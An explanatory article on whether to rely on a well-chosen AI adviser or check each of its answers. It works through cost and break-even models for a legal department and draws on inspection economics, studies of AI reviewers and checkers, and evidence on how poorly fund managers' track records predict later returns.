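# Choosing a trusted AI adviser or checking each piece of its advice

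## The choice between picking an adviser and checking its advice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give medical, legal, financial and strategic advice to many people, mostly through chatbots and specialist tools built on language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a question. Some of that advice is wrong, and the person who acts on it usually bears the consequences. Users can limit the harm by choosing a system carefully and then following its advice, or by checking each answer before acting on it. Most people do some of both without deciding how much of each they want.

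Such use is already common. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the legal-software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had asked AI a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. In finance, The Week's *AI*, a press digest on chatbots as financial advisers, describes a Dallas recruiter who discovered that her retirement savings were in a fund meant for someone retiring in 2015. ChatGPT urged her to invest more aggressively, which was sensible for a woman in her early thirties. She also reviewed the changes with a human adviser.

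### Hiring the manager or vetting the trades

Investors have faced the same choice for much longer. A pension board typically hires a fund manager and leaves the trades to the manager, so nearly all its effort goes into the hiring. The Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), in *Selecting Third-Party Investment Professionals for Pension Fund Assets*, advises public boards to compare candidates' returns over three, five and ten years, take references from other pension clients, and review the manager they hire at least once a year.

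US law on private pension plans divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the US Department of Labor's *Meeting Your Fiduciary Responsibilities*, an employer that appoints a bank, an insurance company or a registered adviser as investment manager is responsible for the selection but not liable for the manager's individual decisions. The employer must still monitor the manager from time to time, but it does not have to review every purchase. In a legal brief quoted in InvestmentNews' *Appointing and monitoring a 401(k) investment manager under ERISA*, the department argued that direct oversight of the investments would duplicate the manager's job.

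An investment committee that vets every trade is checking each piece of advice instead of relying on its choice of adviser. Some committees have the power to do this. *Investment Committee*, from Emory University, describes one that may authorise purchases and sales of securities as well as generally overseeing the university's investments. Ordinary US brokerage clients have this power by default, because a broker needs their approval before each trade unless they have given written authority to trade without it. *Discretionary Trading*, from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, includes the case of a Florida representative who placed 14 trades in three customers' accounts without asking. The customers had already discussed his general strategy with him, but FINRA still fined and suspended him because discussing a strategy did not amount to approving a trade.

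Adviser ranking applies the pension board's method to AI by comparing whole systems on past or test performance and choosing one to rely on. Advice ranking uses the committee's method of scoring individual answers and acting only on those that score well enough, or on the best of several. The board does most of its work once, while the committee has to repeat its work for every trade.

The analogy is imperfect because a pension sponsor that selects its manager properly is not legally liable for the manager's trades, whereas a company that signs a bad contract on the advice of a carefully chosen AI system is still bound by it.

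### A legal department with 1,000 questions

Suppose a company's legal department asks an AI system 1,000 questions a year, such as how much notice a dismissal requires or whether a late delivery allows the company to cancel an order. Each time the department acts on a wrong answer, the company loses $50,000. An independent law firm answers a question correctly for $2,000.

These figures are illustrative and simplified. Real law firms also make mistakes, and errors vary enormously in cost, so the $50,000 is best read as an average over many wrong answers, most of which may do no harm while a few do a great deal. The setting is ordinary, though: *New Research* (Pasternak, 2026) presents a survey of 300 in-house legal professionals that reports efficiencies from AI in legal departments and among their outside counsel. The survey was run by Everlaw, a software vendor with an interest in the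 result. Pasternak adds that law firms are passing some of the savings on to clients, which would lower the $2,000 over time.

At these prices, the department could send every question to counsel for $2 million a year and avoid AI errors altogether. Using the AI makes sense only if it improves on that option. Four concepts help determine whether it does.

An adviser's error rate is the share of its answers that would cause harm if someone acted on them. If 30 of the department's 1,000 answers are wrong in this sense, the error rate is 3%. A misspelt party name that changes no decision does not count as an error.

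A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an answer, and it is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system might attach 0.95 to an answer about a statutory notice period and 0.60 to one about whether a foreign court would enforce a clause.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the department collects all the answers marked 0.90 and nine in ten are correct, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If only seven in ten are correct, the system is overconfident. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful, because they may rank the answers correctly by reliability even when the numbers are too high.

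Escalation means sending a question to a human expert instead of acting on the AI's answer. For example, the department escalates when it gets a doubtful reply about a merger from the system and pays counsel $2,000 to deal with it.

### Routing and abstention

Routing and cascading are two methods that combine picking an adviser with checking its advice. Routing chooses which model will answer each question. The legal department might send tax questions to one model and employment questions to another. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes between systems that choose a model based only on the question and systems that decide after seeing a first response. Choosing beforehand is still a judgement about advisers, but it is made for every question instead of once. Deciding afterwards involves judging the advice itself, as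 in what Moslem and Kelleher call cascading, where a small, cheap model answers first and a larger one takes over only if the first answer looks inadequate.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes abstention as withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. In the usual design, the system scores its uncertainty about each answer and replies only when the score falls below a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out this design formally. A stricter threshold can lower the error rate among the answers given, but it leaves more questions unanswered, and each unanswered question costs $2,000 in the running example. This is advice ranking in form, since the system judges each answer separately. But when the score comes from the answering model itself, the department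 is relying on the model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty, which is a property of the adviser.

### Why good advice is hard to recognise

High-stakes advice seldom proves right or wrong quickly. If every piece of advice did, the choice would matter much less, because the department would soon learn which system to trust and which kinds of answer to doubt.

The outcomes of advice may arrive late or not at all. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the research organisation Ought, lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks where nobody has outcomes to learn from. Much legal work has the same problem. A badly drafted liability clause causes harm only if a dispute involves it, perhaps six years after signing, and if no dispute ever does, nobody can tell from the outcome that the clause was bad.

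The department also makes few decisions of any one kind. Suppose that only 20 of its questions in a year concern acquisitions. If errors are independent, a system that gets 10% of such questions wrong has about a 12% chance of answering all 20 correctly (0.9²⁰), and a system that gets 3% wrong has about a 54% chance. A year without errors is therefore evidence that the department has the better system, but it is far from proof.

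A wrong answer also costs the department far more than a right one saves. Each right answer it uses saves $2,000 in fees. A wrong one costs $50,000, which is $48,000 more than counsel would have charged, so it cancels the savings from 24 right ones. Users therefore can't tell whether the system saves money just from how often it has been helpful.

Even a visible outcome can mislead, because a good decision can turn out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds and the result, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a 55-year-old man has a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, with an 8% risk of death. The physician's decision to operate scored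 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. Across seven matched pairs, the version with the successful outcome scored 0.70 higher on average. In a related experiment, the participants who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count, but still counted them. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

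Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes have some value as evidence. Someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a hint of poor judgement. The outcomes of a series of similar decisions also give some information about the odds, much as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck show how many cards are red. The legal department can learn from the results of several hundred routine contract questions, but very little from one acquisition that went wrong. If it drops its AI system because of that acquisition, it may be reacting to bad luck. The opposite mistake, keeping a system whose bad advice has not yet led to a lawsuit, is probably more common and harder to notice.

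### What each approach takes for granted

People who rank advisers assume that past quality predicts future quality. For that to be true, the record must be accurate, future questions must resemble those in the record, and the system must stay the same. The assumption has held up poorly for fund managers. Goyal and Wahal (2008) found in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* that pension sponsors hired managers after high returns that did not continue. But an AI system is easier to examine than a fund manager, because a buyer can test it on hundreds of questions with known answers before relying on it.

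Advice ranking assumes that someone can tell a good answer from a bad one at an affordable cost. If a proper check costs the department $2,000, it might as well have asked counsel. When a client facing a charge in Kansas brings Davies, a lawyer, a promising Tennessee ruling from a chatbot, Davies has to read the ruling, find out whether the same rule holds in Kansas, and compare the facts of the two cases. The client may pay for that time. Finding the case on the court's website is not enough, because the judge may never have said what the chatbot claims. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability*, hardly a month passes without another attorney finding an AI-invented error in a court filing.

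Some faults do not show in the answer. In another of Davies's examples, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract, and the chatbot correctly points her to the relevant paragraph. A lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she heard of the delay. Someone who checked the chatbot's reply against the contract would approve it without noticing that this question was missing.

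Philosophers call this difficulty the novice/expert problem. A layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) describes two broad options, which are to assess the issue oneself or to assess the reliability of the people testifying. These correspond closely to advice ranking and adviser ranking. Levy considers the first option extremely unpromising for novices, because they would need to learn much of what the experts know. But he allows that judging between given answers may take less expertise than producing one. This matters because if checking were always as hard as answering, nobody without a lawyer's training could usefully check legal advice.

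In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) was more hopeful about assessing the experts, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments each side presents, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Arguments can help a reader judge either the advice or the adviser. Readers are judging the advice if they can verify the premises and see that they support the conclusion. If they can only observe that one expert rebuts every objection while the other has no reply, they are judging the adviser, and Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor guides to knowledge. This warning is quite relevant to chatbots, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

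Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria solve the novice's problem. For example, agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views independently enough, and judging that takes expertise in the field. His doubts apply only partly to the legal department, whose lawyers are not novices and can pay $2,000 to find out whether any answer is correct. A layperson caught in a dispute over climate science cannot do that. His doubts apply better to a private user with a medical worry.

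Users' ability to check advice depends on the setting. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a paper on everyday chatbot use, treats independent checking as effectively impossible at the moment of decision in many decision-support settings, whereas chatbot users can quickly compare a fact with outside sources. But people who can check don't always do so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who had both a chatbot and ordinary web search available, and found that the decision to check depended mainly on their existing perceptions, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the properties of the answer. Some checked regardless, and others trusted by default. People in the second group may believe they are checking each piece of advice when in practice they have picked an adviser without looking at its record.

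In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on using AI to do AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output, such as a textbook, from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it, including who or what wrote the book. He observes that most real evaluation mixes the two, and that the process matters more as the ability to judge outputs weakens. That suggests relying on adviser ranking where answers are hardest to check. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is making an honest effort to do the work well, but such evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

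Either assumption can fail without the other, so neither approach is always better. The better one is whichever has the smaller expected loss. For the legal department, that means the average yearly cost of the wrong answers it acts on, plus what it spends on choosing a system, checking answers and paying outside counsel. The pension board's approach tends to do better when the system is very reliable and its answers are expensive to check, and the committee's when the system is mediocre but its errors are cheap to spot. The choice between them depends on the error rate, the price of a check and the share of errors that the check catches.

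## Working out when checking an answer pays

The legal department can follow the AI's answers, check each answer before following it, send every question to outside counsel, or replace the AI system with a better one. If the department can bear an occasional large loss, it should choose the policy with the lowest average cost per question.

### The cost of each policy

Let q be the adviser's error rate, c the cost of acting on a wrong answer, R the cost of having counsel redo an answer, and v the cost of a check. The checker, a person or another model, flags a share s of wrong answers (its detection rate) and a share f of right answers (its false alarm rate). Suppose the department's AI system errs on 5% of questions, and a $150 check flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. As before, c is $50,000 and R is $2,000.

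Following the adviser costs qc per question on average, which is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. Escalating every question costs R, or $2,000, per question. So at this error rate, using the AI without checks is worse than not using it.

The cost of checking has three parts. The department pays v for every answer. It pays R whenever the checker flags something, which happens with probability qs for a wrong answer and (1 − q)f for a right one. It also loses c when a wrong answer gets past the checker, with probability q(1 − s). The total is

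v + R(qs + (1 − q)f) + q(1 − s)c

With the department's numbers, that is $150 + $260 + $750 = $1,160. Over a year, the system gives 50 wrong answers. The checker flags 35 of them and misses 15. Those 15 are escaped errors, wrong answers that pass every check and that someone acts on, and they account for $750,000 of the $1.16 million total. The checker also flags 95 right answers, so nearly three-quarters of the referrals to counsel are unnecessary.

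A replacement system with error rate p costs pc per question if nobody checks it. That is less than $1,160 only if the system errs on less than about 2.3% of questions. A system that errs on 2% would cost $1,000 per question unchecked, but the department could reduce that to $674 by checking that system's answers too.

| Policy | Cost per question at 5% errors | Wrong answers acted on per year | Cost per question at 2% errors | Wrong answers acted on per year |
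|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser | $2,500 | 50 | $1,000 | 20 |
| Check every answer | $1,160 | 15 | $674 | 6 |
| Escalate everything | $2,000 | 0 | $2,000 | 0 |

Checking also reduces the value of a better adviser. Each percentage point of error costs $500 per question without checks but $162 with them, because the checker catches most of the extra errors. A department that checks should therefore pay at most $486 more per question for the 2% system, while one that doesn't check could justify paying $1,500 more.

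### The break-even error rate

The break-even error rate is the adviser error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. When an answer is right, a check wastes v + fR on average, which is $350 here. When an answer is wrong, a check saves s(c − R) − v, or $33,450. Checking therefore pays if there is at least one wrong answer for about every 96 right ones. In general, the break-even rate is

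(v + fR) / (sc − (s − f)R)

which comes to $350/$33,800, or about 1.04%.

If the adviser errs on more than about 10.2% of questions, checking costs more than the $2,000 per question of escalating to counsel, so the department should escalate everything. The case for checking is strongest at a 4% error rate, where following the advice unchecked and escalating both cost $2,000. Even there, the department should pay no more than $1,152 for this check. If it costs more, checking is not the best policy at any error rate.

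False alarms strongly affect the break-even rate. If the checker raised none, the rate would fall to 0.45%, and if it flagged 30% of right answers, the rate would rise to 2.2%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which examines language models as citation checkers, also finds that false alarms are a problem. When few citations are false, most flags are mistaken, so checking with a language model is worthwhile only where errors are common or where people later filter out the false alarms. Such checks also cost about a hundred times as much as simple rule-based tools. The department might run a cheap tool to confirm that cited cases exist, and have a junior lawyer review any flags before they go to counsel.

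### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face the same problem with parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis*, cited here from the Spanish edition, *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*. If inspecting one part costs k₁ and finding a defect only after assembly costs an extra k₂, the factory should inspect no parts when the share of defective parts is below k₁/k₂ and all of them when it is above.

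For a perfect checker (s = 1 and f = 0), the break-even formula becomes v/(c − R), which for the legal department is $150/$48,000, or 0.31%. When nothing distinguishes the answers in advance, each additional check has the same expected gain or loss, so the rule is to check all of them or none. If the department can separate routine questions from difficult ones, it should apply the rule to each group. It might follow the AI on a group with 0.5% errors, check a group with 5%, and escalate a group with 15%.

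One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every incoming integrated circuit for 30 cents. Replacing a defective circuit after assembly cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% were defective. About 0.015% were. The manufacturer was wasting 29.6 cents per circuit, which, with 60 circuits in a set, came to almost 10% of the manufacturing cost.

In another example, reviewing a bank transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking broke even at one error per 2,000 transactions. The bank's section made at least one error per 1,000, so Deming recommended checking every transaction. But he also observed that a checker of clerical work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, and checking barely pays for itself. Deming preferred to have two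 people do critical work separately and have a machine compare the results.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the conditions for the rule. The rule covers one kind of part at a time, and the share of defective parts must be stable. Replacements must be available. The factory must also test the finished product, which fails if the part is defective and passes if it is not. This last condition fits legal advice worst, because nobody tests a contract before it takes effect.

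Stability may also be a problem, because a vendor can update an AI system and a department's questions can change. Papadakis, an industrial inspection specialist writing in 1985, calls stability a critical assumption of Deming's criterion. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of the cases Papadakis analysed, factories had still not managed this after a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Deming wanted even the factories that had stopped inspecting everything to look at some deliveries and keep separate records for each supplier, so that they would still have information.

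The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to obtain. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but points out that most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to price. The department does not need an exact figure, because at a 5% error rate, checking is the cheapest policy whenever an error costs between about $11,700 and $106,000.

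### How thoroughly to check

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for choosing how thoroughly to check. The next level of checking is worth buying if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a $150 check catches 70% of the department's wrong answers and a $400 check catches 90%, with the same false alarm rate. If the adviser errs on 5% of questions, the extra $250 prevents $480 of expected loss. If it errs on 2%, the extra $250 prevents only $192, so the cheaper check is better.

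That paper also explains why even a perfect check can have limited value. In the chains of AI agents it models, a check catches errors inherited from an earlier step but not those an agent introduces itself. Similarly, a lawyer who confirms every citation in an answer has not tested the reasoning built on them.

The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the depth of checking vary continuously. He treats checking as a search for an error, in which κ is the average time it takes to find one that is there. A worker who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), so the first minutes are the most productive. The worker chooses V to minimise the total cost, with R and c now also in minutes:

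V + q[(1 − exp(−V/κ))R + exp(−V/κ)c]

After V minutes, the chance that the answer contains an error that the worker hasn't found is q·exp(−V/κ). One more minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R. The worker should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute, which happens when

q·exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the rate of escaped errors. The right side is Lijo's break-even error rate, which does not depend on q. If the adviser errs less often than the break-even rate, the worker should not check. If it errs more often, the worker should check until the escaped errors are down to κ/(c − R), however many there were to begin with. So as long as the adviser's error rate stays above break-even, a better AI model saves checking time but does not reduce escaped errors.

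We can apply this to the legal department by measuring everything in dollars and ignoring false alarms. If $150 of checking catches 70% of errors, κ is about $125 and the break-even rate is 0.26%. The best amount to spend on checking is then about $369 per answer from the 5% adviser and $254 per answer from the 2% adviser. About 2.6 wrong answers a year will go undetected with either adviser. The better adviser is still worth having because it lowers the total cost per question from $593 to $419. But if the department wants fewer errors, it needs a cheaper way to find them, such as answers that link each claim to the relevant paragraph of a statute.

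Besides the absence of false alarms, the model assumes that each answer contains at most one error that matters, that corrected answers are right, and that the chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve. It also assumes that the worker knows the true error rate, counts all the later costs, and decides in advance how long to check.

The rate of escaped errors stays constant only under some of these assumptions. When Lijo tried detection curves with other shapes, the rate varied with the adviser's error rate. It also varies if the worker stops at the first error found. In his main example, where the break-even rate is 0.85%, the escaped error rate is then 0.84% with an adviser that errs on 2% of tasks, slightly higher than the 0.60% with one that errs on 30%. If a check can be exhaustive, as when there are only nine figures to look up, a worker who completes it misses no errors.

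For any detection curve, a worker who underestimates the adviser's error rate never checks more than a well-informed one and usually checks less, which makes the work faster but worse. With the exponential curve, overestimating the adviser's reliability tenfold costs up to 6.7κ per task, whereas underestimating it tenfold costs 1.4κ. For the department, whose adviser has a 5% error rate, those mistakes would cost about $835 and $175 per question, so it is safer to guess too high when the error rate is uncertain.

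### Giving a reviewer the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. An AI model drafted short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the original figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

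When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, three-quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half of the reviews (54%) checked every figure, and from 10% upwards all of them did. This resembles Deming's rule more than Lijo's gradual curve, even though partial checks had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

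Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained errors, when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. The false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused expected losses of 135 minutes. The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become worse at recognising errors.

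The reviewer's behaviour was reasonable given the claimed 3% error rate, which is below the 4.5% break-even rate. Lijo also tried instructing the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not help much. It described the 3% figure as unverified in 26 of 40 reviews and then checked nothing. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, with the costs written into the instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. But it illustrates how much the decision to check depends on an accurate error rate, and establishing rates this low takes hundreds of careful audits.

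### When the checker does not bear the loss

So far, whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss from errors. In a company, an employee often does the checking while the company bears most of the loss. Suppose the $150 check is entirely a staff lawyer's own effort. It catches an error on 3.5% of questions, so a lawyer who considers only personal consequences will skip it unless a missed error would hurt them at least as much as losing about $4,300. If the lawyer skips the check, the company loses $1,340 per question.

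*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. The worker weighs success and failure against effort, but the institution has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the worker's effort. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best choice is to hand over all of them or none. A slight change in the worker's skill or in the AI can therefore make the worker switch abruptly from careful manual work to unchecked delegation.

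So a better AI can lead to worse results. In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose a worker is poor at spotting AI errors and manual work takes them 2 units of effort. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, the extra failures from delegating would lose this worker 2.1 units, so they would do the task by hand. At 65%, the loss is only 1.4 units, so the worker delegates, and the institution's success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

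The worker in this example is neither careless nor misinformed, so training about AI errors might not help. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking, where the institution can observe it, makes checked delegation more common and shrinks the range of cases in which quality falls. To show how real data could be used in the model, they also use records of a clinician reading 38 sets of chest images. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases fully right, compared with 17 alone, a difference too small to mean much.

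People and models with the right incentives can still buy the wrong checks. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven AI models a series of decisions about whether to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner, and told them all the odds and prices. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to buy no test before the work began, but six of the seven models regularly bought one. In one case, six models bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced later losses by only 0.046.

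Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the next decision. A legal department makes the same mistake if it pays for a check on a contract that it will sign whatever the checker finds. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42 such tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the study's 324 scenarios, so the task is within reach of current models. Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model checks is a poor measure of how well it judges its partners.

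### Losses that would be ruinous

All these formulas compare averages. An average is a reasonable guide for a company that can absorb a bad year and wait for better ones, but not for one that a single bad contract could bankrupt. The $50,000 average may include such a contract. Suppose that 1 in 100 wrong answers costs $4 million, enough to bankrupt the company, and the other 99 cost about $10,000 each. The average is still about $50,000.

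The department's adviser errs on 5% of questions. If the department follows its advice without checking, the chance of a ruinous loss within a year is about 39%. Checking reduces this to 14%, which most owners would still find unacceptable. With an adviser that errs on only 1% of questions, just below the break-even rate, the unchecked risk is still nearly 10% a year.

One response is to cap the probability of ruin. If the owners will accept a 1% chance per year, escaped errors can affect no more than about 0.1% of questions. The department must then choose the cheapest policy that meets this limit, even if another policy has a lower average cost. An adviser can go unchecked only if its error rate is below 0.1%, about a tenth of the ordinary break-even rate. For the adviser with a 5% error rate, the check must catch 98% of errors. On Lijo's curve, this would raise the total cost only from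 $593 to about $635 per question. But it is doubtful that any checker can go from catching 70% of errors to catching 98% just by spending longer, since some faults do not show in the answer. If the checker is a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the adviser, extra time may help even less.

A cap on the worst possible loss is stricter. No check removes all risk, so the department can't act on an AI answer to any question where an error could cost more than the cap. It has to sort its questions by what is at stake before looking at any answers. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 questions, such as those about acquisitions, carry a risk of ruin. Sending these to counsel costs $100,000 a year. An error on any of the other 950 costs only about $10,000, which raises the break-even rate to about 6%. The adviser's 5% error rate is below that, so the department should follow its advice on those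 questions without checking. The total cost is about $575,000 a year, half that of checking everything, with no remaining risk of ruin.

This works only if the department can recognise the dangerous questions. If it mistakes five of the 50 for routine ones, it faces about a 5% chance of ruin each year. Still, the objection about averages is a better argument for escalating a few questions than for checking all of them.

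Insurance can also cap the loss. With the 5% adviser and the $150 check, a fair premium for the $4 million losses would be about $600,000 a year, far more than sending the 50 questions to counsel would cost. Insurance would make more sense where nobody can tell in advance which questions are dangerous. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies that can price and insure the results of AI work to gain an advantage as checking becomes the scarce resource.

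Catalini and colleagues also warn that companies may find it profitable to use AI without checks because other people bear part of the risk. Bankruptcy creates this incentive because a company with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than that. A $4 million error costs it only $1 million, which lowers its average cost per error to about $20,000 and raises its break-even error rate from 1.04% to about 2.7%. At error rates between those two, the company saves money by not checking, and its creditors and clients pay the rest of the cost of the worst errors.

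## What fund selection shows about choosing by track record

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the adviser's error rate, and a buyer who has not measured that rate must infer it from the adviser's record. Investors have long chosen fund managers by their records, and researchers have found that past returns are a poor guide to later performance. Part of the reason is specific to financial markets, so the result does not apply directly to AI.

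### Whether winning funds keep winning

Every year, S&P Dow Jones Indices counts how many successful US funds stay successful. It licenses market indices to the managers of index funds, so it has an interest in showing that active managers do badly. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues give the count to the end of 2025 in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*. They ranked actively managed funds by their return in each calendar year against other funds of the same type, then counted how many top performers stayed at the top every year afterwards. Each ranking includes all the funds that existed at the time, even those that later closed. Leaving those out would have distorted the results.

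The count should be compared with the number of funds that would stay at the top by luck. If each year's ranking were random, a fund in the top half in 2021 would have a one-in-two chance of being there in each later year, and 6.25% of the original group would stay there for all four following years (0.5⁴). For the top quarter, the figure is 0.4% (0.25⁴).

| Starting group | Funds at start | Stayed every year | Expected by luck |
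|---|---|---|---|
| Large-cap, top quarter, 2021 to 2025 | 164 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Large-cap, top half, 2021 to 2025 | 334 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| All US share funds, top half, 2021 to 2025 | 1,010 | 7.9% | 6.25% |
| Large-cap, top quarter, 2023 to 2025 | 173 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
| Large-cap, top half, 2023 to 2025 | 338 | 49.4% | 25% |

None of the 164 large-cap funds (those that invest in big companies) in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025. Luck alone would have left less than one, so a count of zero is weak evidence. The top-half figure is more useful. Fifteen of 334 funds stayed, and luck would have left about 21, a difference within the range of ordinary random variation. Ganti and colleagues conclude that active managers who do well tend to be lucky, and the results for large-cap funds over these five years are consistent with that.

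Over three years, by contrast, 50 of the 173 large-cap funds (29%) in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there through 2025, compared with about 11 expected by luck. In the previous edition of the scorecard, the same figure was 0%. A jump to 29% in one year suggests that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, so the result is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if each year were a separate test.

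The 2021 group supports the same conclusion. Of its 334 top-half large-cap funds, 196 were still in the top half after 2022 and only 23 after 2023. The market probably began to favour a different kind of share, since so many managers are unlikely to have lost their skill in the same year. A manager with three good years in a row may therefore have been lucky only once, in holding the right kind of share when the run began.

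The rankings are unreliable over longer periods. Of the large-cap funds in the top quarter for 2020–2022, 6% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, while 49% of those in the bottom quarter moved to the top. An investor who chose the worst funds would have done far better than one who chose the best. This reversal doesn't always happen, though. Over two consecutive five-year periods, the large-cap funds that did best in the first period did somewhat better in the second than those that had done worst.

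Of the US share funds in the bottom quarter by performance for 2016–2020, 23% closed or merged in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Ganti and colleagues describe this as persistent poor performance. However, low returns drive investors away, so a company may close a fund that would have recovered. Only 5% of the bottom-quarter funds were in the bottom quarter again in the second five years, while 31% of the top-quarter funds fell into it.

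Track records were more useful for some bond funds. Among high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, 18 of the 38 in the top quarter for 2016–2020 were in the top quarter again for 2021–2025. The sample is small, but the usefulness of a track record seems to depend on the market.

### The dispute over S&P's method

S&P's better-known companion report, the SPIVA scorecard, counts how many funds fail to beat an index. In May 2026, finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argued that the scorecard makes active funds look worse than they are. The Active Managers Council, an advocacy group within a trade association, commissioned their study, according to Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*.

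The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) lists the three changes the professors made to S&P's method. They gave large funds more weight, compared active funds with real index funds instead of an index with no costs, and credited closed funds with their returns before closing, whereas S&P counts every closure as a failure. With these changes, 55% of the money in active US share funds did worse than index funds over 20 years, while S&P's figure is 92% of funds. S&P replied that counting each fund equally measures managers' performance regardless of fund size.

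Most of this does not affect the persistence results, because those compare active funds with one another and not with an index. The point about closed funds matters a little, though. Ganti and colleagues expect half of the winners in one five-year period to win again in the next if returns are random, and they report that share funds fell well short of this. Only 30% of top-half US share funds stayed in the top half, but another 36% had closed, merged or changed their investment style. Among the funds that S&P could still rank in the same category, 47% stayed in the top half, which is close to the half expected by chance.

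Powell, who works for a company that sells index portfolios, points out that both sides of the SPIVA dispute describe the past. Even if active funds did better than S&P reports, an investor would have needed to know in advance which ones to buy.

### Professional buyers do no better

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* covers 3,400 pension sponsors between 1994 and 2003. These sponsors hired managers whose high returns then stopped, even though they had staff, consultants and formal interviews that might be expected to help them choose better than private investors. If they had kept the managers they fired, they would have earned about the same as they did with the replacements.

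Researchers could make that comparison only because they could see what the fired managers did next. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) extended the idea to every manager a sponsor could have hired. It covered 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US sponsors between 2002 and 2017. For each decision, it listed the other managers offering the same kind of investment in the same year. A typical manager on the list had about a 1% chance of being hired.

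Sponsors were about 29% more likely to hire a manager at the 75th percentile of past returns than one at the 25th. But personal connections between the manager's staff and the sponsor's raised the chance of being hired by 18%, and strong connections raised it by 69%. Connections mattered most for small managers and when a sponsor was hiring a manager for the first time. In these cases the sponsor knows least and might have the most to learn from a personal contact.

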